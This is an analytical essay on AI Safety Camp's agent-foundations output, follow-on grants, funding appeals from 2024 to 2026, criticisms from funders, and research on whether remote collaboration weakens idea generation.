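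For comparison, Arb Research estimated from the LTFF's records that a year's grant for someone learning to do safety research averaged $53,000, and that a year of an existing researcher's work cost about $80,000. The evaluators tentatively preferred creating a new researcher to funding a typical project, but acknowledged that this depends on whether the field is short of people or money. A year later Ellen himself wrote that the bottlenecks had shifted to funding salaries and managing organisations. If so, a new researcher mostly competes with existing ones for the same grants. That must be especially true in agent foundations, which has few paid posts.

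The evaluators didn't judge the quality of anyone's research because they thought it would be too difficult, so a forum post and a major theorem would each count as one publication. This is a serious gap for theory, where one good result could matter more than all the rest.

### How much of the output is theory

The organisers' public list of what teams produced up to AISC9 has 78 entries, not counting a duplicate and five projects that had published nothing when the list was last updated. In the table, an entry counts as theory if it mainly defines, proves or argues something about agents in general: what they want, how they choose or learn, what structure they have, or whether anyone can control them. Software, surveys, policy work, failure scenarios and experiments on particular models don't count. Ten entries are borderline, such as a post on AI debate and several on agents with more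 than one objective.

| Edition | Listed outputs | Theory papers | Theory posts | Borderline | Theory teams, out of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| AISC2 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| AISC3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 9 |
| AISC4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| AISC5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 12 |
| AISC6 | 17 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 of 13 |
| AISC7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
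| AISC8 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 16 |
| AISC9 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 29 |
| Total | 78 | 3 | 16 | 10 | 13 of 103 |

About a quarter of the output is theory, but the entries vary widely in size. Jobst Heitzig's whole series on aspirations counts as one entry, while the modularity team wrote four of the five theory posts from AISC6. The number of teams is therefore a better guide to how much theory the camp supports.

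All three theory papers on the list began at in-person camps, but the list is incomplete and so overstates the evidence against the online format. It omits two papers from online camps. One is the 2024 paper on aspirations with several quantities, which came out of Heitzig's project, and the other is Abram Demski's paper on trust, which appeared after the list ends. Counting those, in-person camps produced three papers and online camps produced two. The online camps had many more projects, though, so their rate per project is still much lower.

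Theory teams made up 6 of the 24 projects at the first three camps, but only 6 of the 76 at the online editions up to 2024. Readers can check whether that share has changed since by applying the same rule to the projects announced for later editions.

AI Safety Camp (2024) announced 32 projects for 2025, three of them under "Agent Foundations". One was Demski's, and another, led by Matthias Mayer, extended a mathematical framework for telling causes from effects even when one variable completely determines another. In the third, Johannes Mayer's team hoped to design the algorithms of intelligence by hand instead of letting training produce them. The attempt to formalise uncontrollability also meets the rule, so 4 of the 32 projects count. Benjamin Kolb's project on soft optimisation doesn't count because it was mainly experimental.

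Of the 27 projects that AI Safety Camp announced for 2026, the three led by Heitzig, Matt Farr and Sahil Kulshrestha count as theory, though only Heitzig's is mathematical in the usual sense. Theory's share was about 13 per cent in 2025 and 11 per cent in 2026, compared with 8 per cent at the earlier online editions. But the earlier figure includes only teams with a listed output, while the later ones include every announced project. Theory has probably stayed at around a tenth of the projects since the camp went online.

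Theory accounts for a smaller share of the people. According to AI Safety Camp, the four theory projects of 2025 had ten team members in total, not counting leads and supervisors, while one interpretability project had 22. The ten made up about 6 per cent of the edition's team members.

### Where the follow-on money went

Projects that began at the camp later received about $1.4 million in grants. Ellen listed them individually, and they add up to $1.378 million.

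| Project or field | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for high-risk AI (AISC8) | $594,000 | 43% |
| Uncontrollability of advanced AI (AISC7) | $305,000 | 22% |
| Modelling cooperation (AISC3) | $240,000 | 17% |
| Agent foundations: bounded rationality (AISC1) and modularity (AISC6) | $155,000 | 11% |
| Everything else | $84,000 | 6% |

Agent foundations thus received about a ninth of the money, in two grants. Including the uncontrollability project, which is also theoretical, would raise the share to a third. These totals therefore depend heavily on a few decisions by funders.

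The list probably misses some grants to theorists. The organisers had no record of the modularity grant until Bushnaq told them about it. The list also omits two later LTFF awards, $72,560 to Bushnaq and $60,000 to Altair, which would bring the total for agent foundations to about $288,000. Dovetail's ARIA budget of up to £500,000 could more than double that, though it is hard to say how much of that money Altair and Alfred Harwood got because of the camp.

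### Appeals in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The camp has often been short of money. It had a good year in 2021, when the LTFF gave it $85,000 and another funder gave $35,000. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had been large donors to AI safety, and some of the camp's grants had come from their money, so the camp froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded it back.

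In June 2023 the organisers also froze a year's worth of salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the SFF, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends, which left nothing to pay the organisers.

On 24 January 2024, with that edition under way, AI Safety Camp (2024) announced that it might be the last. The organisers needed at least $28,000 to run even a minimal version the next year. They had drawn up two budgets:

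| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Software and other costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Organisers' salaries | $56,000 (2 people, 4 months) | $126,000 (3 people, 6 months) |
| Stipends | $0 | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

The cheaper version would get teams started but give them no continuous support and leave no time to evaluate the programme. Donors on Manifund eventually gave $65,500, after the site extended the deadline by two weeks. Other private donors added $7,500, and advisers to the SFF directed another $30,000 to the camp. The tenth edition went ahead, and applications rose to 405.

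A year later the organisers sought funding again, asking in *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025) for between $15,000, enough to help ten projects informally, and $300,000, which would pay stipends on 40. A reader asked whether stipends might account for 80 per cent of the cost and only 20 per cent of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that they would make up 76 per cent of the full budget. In her reply, she didn't estimate the benefit or answer the reader's other question, about what participants would have been doing otherwise.

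Ellen described stipends as a commitment device that also lets young researchers avoid side jobs. The stipends were small, at $1,000 for a team member and $1,500 for a lead. Over 140 hours, $1,000 is about $7 an hour. That may matter to someone in a low-income country, and team members there were to be paid first.

The eleventh edition also went ahead, with 27 projects. In the next appeal, the SFF agreed to match donations until 31 March 2026, with up to $90,000 in matching funds still available. AI Safety Camp wanted $126,000 for the basic costs of the twelfth edition and $180,000 to plan further ahead and hire another organiser. Planning further ahead was meant partly to help research agendas that return to the camp repeatedly, as soft optimisation has. For several years, the organisers rarely knew in advance whether there would be another edition.

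### Why some funders stayed away

The January 2024 appeal started a long argument about whether the camp deserved the money. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that funders had declined for a good reason. He pointed out that all but two of the papers the organisers listed dated from 2021 or earlier. Of those two, one was in a journal he considered second-tier and the other was at a workshop. He added that newer programmes, especially MATS, were now more prestigious and probably attracted the best applicants.

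The organisers listed only eight papers, so the apparent decline is based on very few cases. It also depends on how people date the papers. The camp's best-known machine learning paper, on AI systems that learn the wrong goal, began at the 2021 edition and appeared at ICML, a leading conference, in 2022. The output list has since gained five papers from the eighth and ninth editions, but by the rule above none of them is theory. The evidence therefore supports Kwa's point better for theory than for the camp as a whole.

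Kwa also looked at one theory output in detail, the 2023 team's report on soft optimisation. He thought it was slightly weaker than a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks, and guessed that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on it. A member of the team estimated 12 to 15, and pointed out that they were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject. Part-time work had also made it harder. This seems a fair defence of the team, but it also suggests that working evenings for three months is a poor way to produce theory.

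Linsefors replied that the camp had a different aim from MATS. It deliberately accepts people whom selective programmes overlook, and some of them get into MATS later. She and Ellen both thought papers were the wrong measure for a programme meant mainly to let people try research. A former participant agreed that MATS had more impact, but guessed that the camp cost about one-fiftieth as much.

The LTFF evaluator who wasn't interested in most of the projects thought well of the early camps but judged later ones by their project leads and plans. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against a grant. The Arb Research figures come from editions up to 2022, before leads chose their own teams, so if the quality of leads has fallen, the old conversion rate may no longer apply. Linsefors answered that any reader of such a varied list will dislike most of it, and that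 people would disagree about which projects were the good ones. That is probably true, but a donor still can't tell from it whether the average quality of projects has fallen.

Some potential supporters stayed away because of Ellen's views on controlling AI and his campaigning against AI companies. Others may have hesitated because other donors were hesitating. Austin Chen, who made a small donation in 2025, listed the lack of interest from other donors among his reasons for not giving more. Ellen's explanation for 2024 was that the organisers had spent little time networking or explaining their views to funders. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, had turned down one brief request in 2023. The organisers hadn't otherwise applied to it because its programmes didn't fit the camp.

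A reader responding to the appeal for the eleventh edition passed on another complaint, that the camp's scope was "way too broad", and asked AI Safety Camp to let donors fund only technical research or only advocacy. Ellen replied that organisers spend more than half their time on communication and logistics for everyone, and that separate funds could set the groups against each other. Yet a year earlier AI Safety Camp had told donors, "We can earmark your money for whatever you want." A single fund helps theorists because agent foundations attracts few donors and might be among the first fields cut if each had to raise its own money.

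In 2022, an independent alignment researcher who had interviewed participants and mentors made the most useful outside criticism for theory. He had expected the camp's main value to be helping people signal their ability to employers. Afterwards he attributed 35 per cent of the value to letting people test whether the work suited them, 30 per cent to signalling and only 15 per cent to the research itself. He also observed that a short, fixed period favours predictable projects and discourages the floundering that conceptual work involves. This matches the experience of Altair's team, which spent most of its three months getting up to speed.

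The same interviewer found that most people thought they would prefer a remote camp to an in-person one, although they hadn't tried both. He suspected this might be specific to machine learning projects, where people can divide up the code and run experiments separately.

### Does distance make ideas worse?

Larger studies of remote work suggest that he was right to make an exception for other kinds of project. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav (2022) randomly assigned 602 people to work in pairs, in the same room or by video. Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a product and one minute to choose the best. Pairs in the same room had an average of 16.8 ideas, and pairs on video had 14.7, or 12 per cent fewer. Judges rated an average of 7.9 ideas per pair as creative for those in the same room and 6.7 for those on video.

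Video calls didn't make people worse at choosing among their ideas, and may even have helped. Eye-tracking showed that people on video looked more at their partner and less around the room, and Brucks and Levav think this narrower visual focus led them to come up with fewer ideas. They found a similar drop in ideas among 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries, who worked in pairs for about an hour on new products.

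This experiment is more like the start of a camp project, when a team is looking for an approach, than the months that follow. Inventing uses for a household object is very different from finding a proof. A theorist can think alone for a week between calls, so the best ideas may come outside meetings.

Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) studied actual research, using about 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century. They measured whether a paper disrupts its field by looking at who cites it later:

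D = (i − j) / (i + j + k),

where i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its sources. A paper that replaces earlier work has a positive D, because people stop citing what came before. For example, with i = 30, j = 10 and k = 60, D is 0.2.

The chance of a positive score fell from 28 per cent for teams in one place to 22 per cent for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents it fell from 67 to 55 per cent. This may be because members of distant teams were less likely to help conceive the research together and more likely to contribute technical work such as analysing data, according to authors' statements about who did what.

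That is bad news for agent foundations, which consists almost entirely of coming up with ideas and has little routine work to hand to someone in another country. The study isn't an experiment, though, so remote teams may differ in other ways from those that share a building. Citations are also a poor measure for a field that publishes much of its work on forums.

Both studies compare remote with in-person collaboration, but most camp volunteers can't work together in person. A theorist in São Paulo with a day job can join a call or work alone, and neither study measures how much a call improves on working alone. Even if Lin, Frey and Wu's gap applied in full, remote teams would need to produce only about 27 per cent more papers (28/22 ≈ 1.27) to have as many disruptive ones. A format that lets people on different continents form teams could easily make up that difference.

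A third study, by Longqi Yang and colleagues (2022), may be more relevant to the camp's actual weakness. They followed more than 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States as the company switched to remote work in 2020. They estimated that remote work cut the share of collaboration time people spent with contacts outside their own group by about a quarter. The camp's surveys show a similar decline in people's willingness to ask other teams for help.

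AI Safety Camp told donors that the commissioned evaluation would examine whether in-person camps did more good than online ones. But Arb Research tracked the careers only of participants in online editions, partly to avoid differences between locations. The 75 participants in the first three camps would be the obvious comparison, and at least seven years of their subsequent careers can now be examined.
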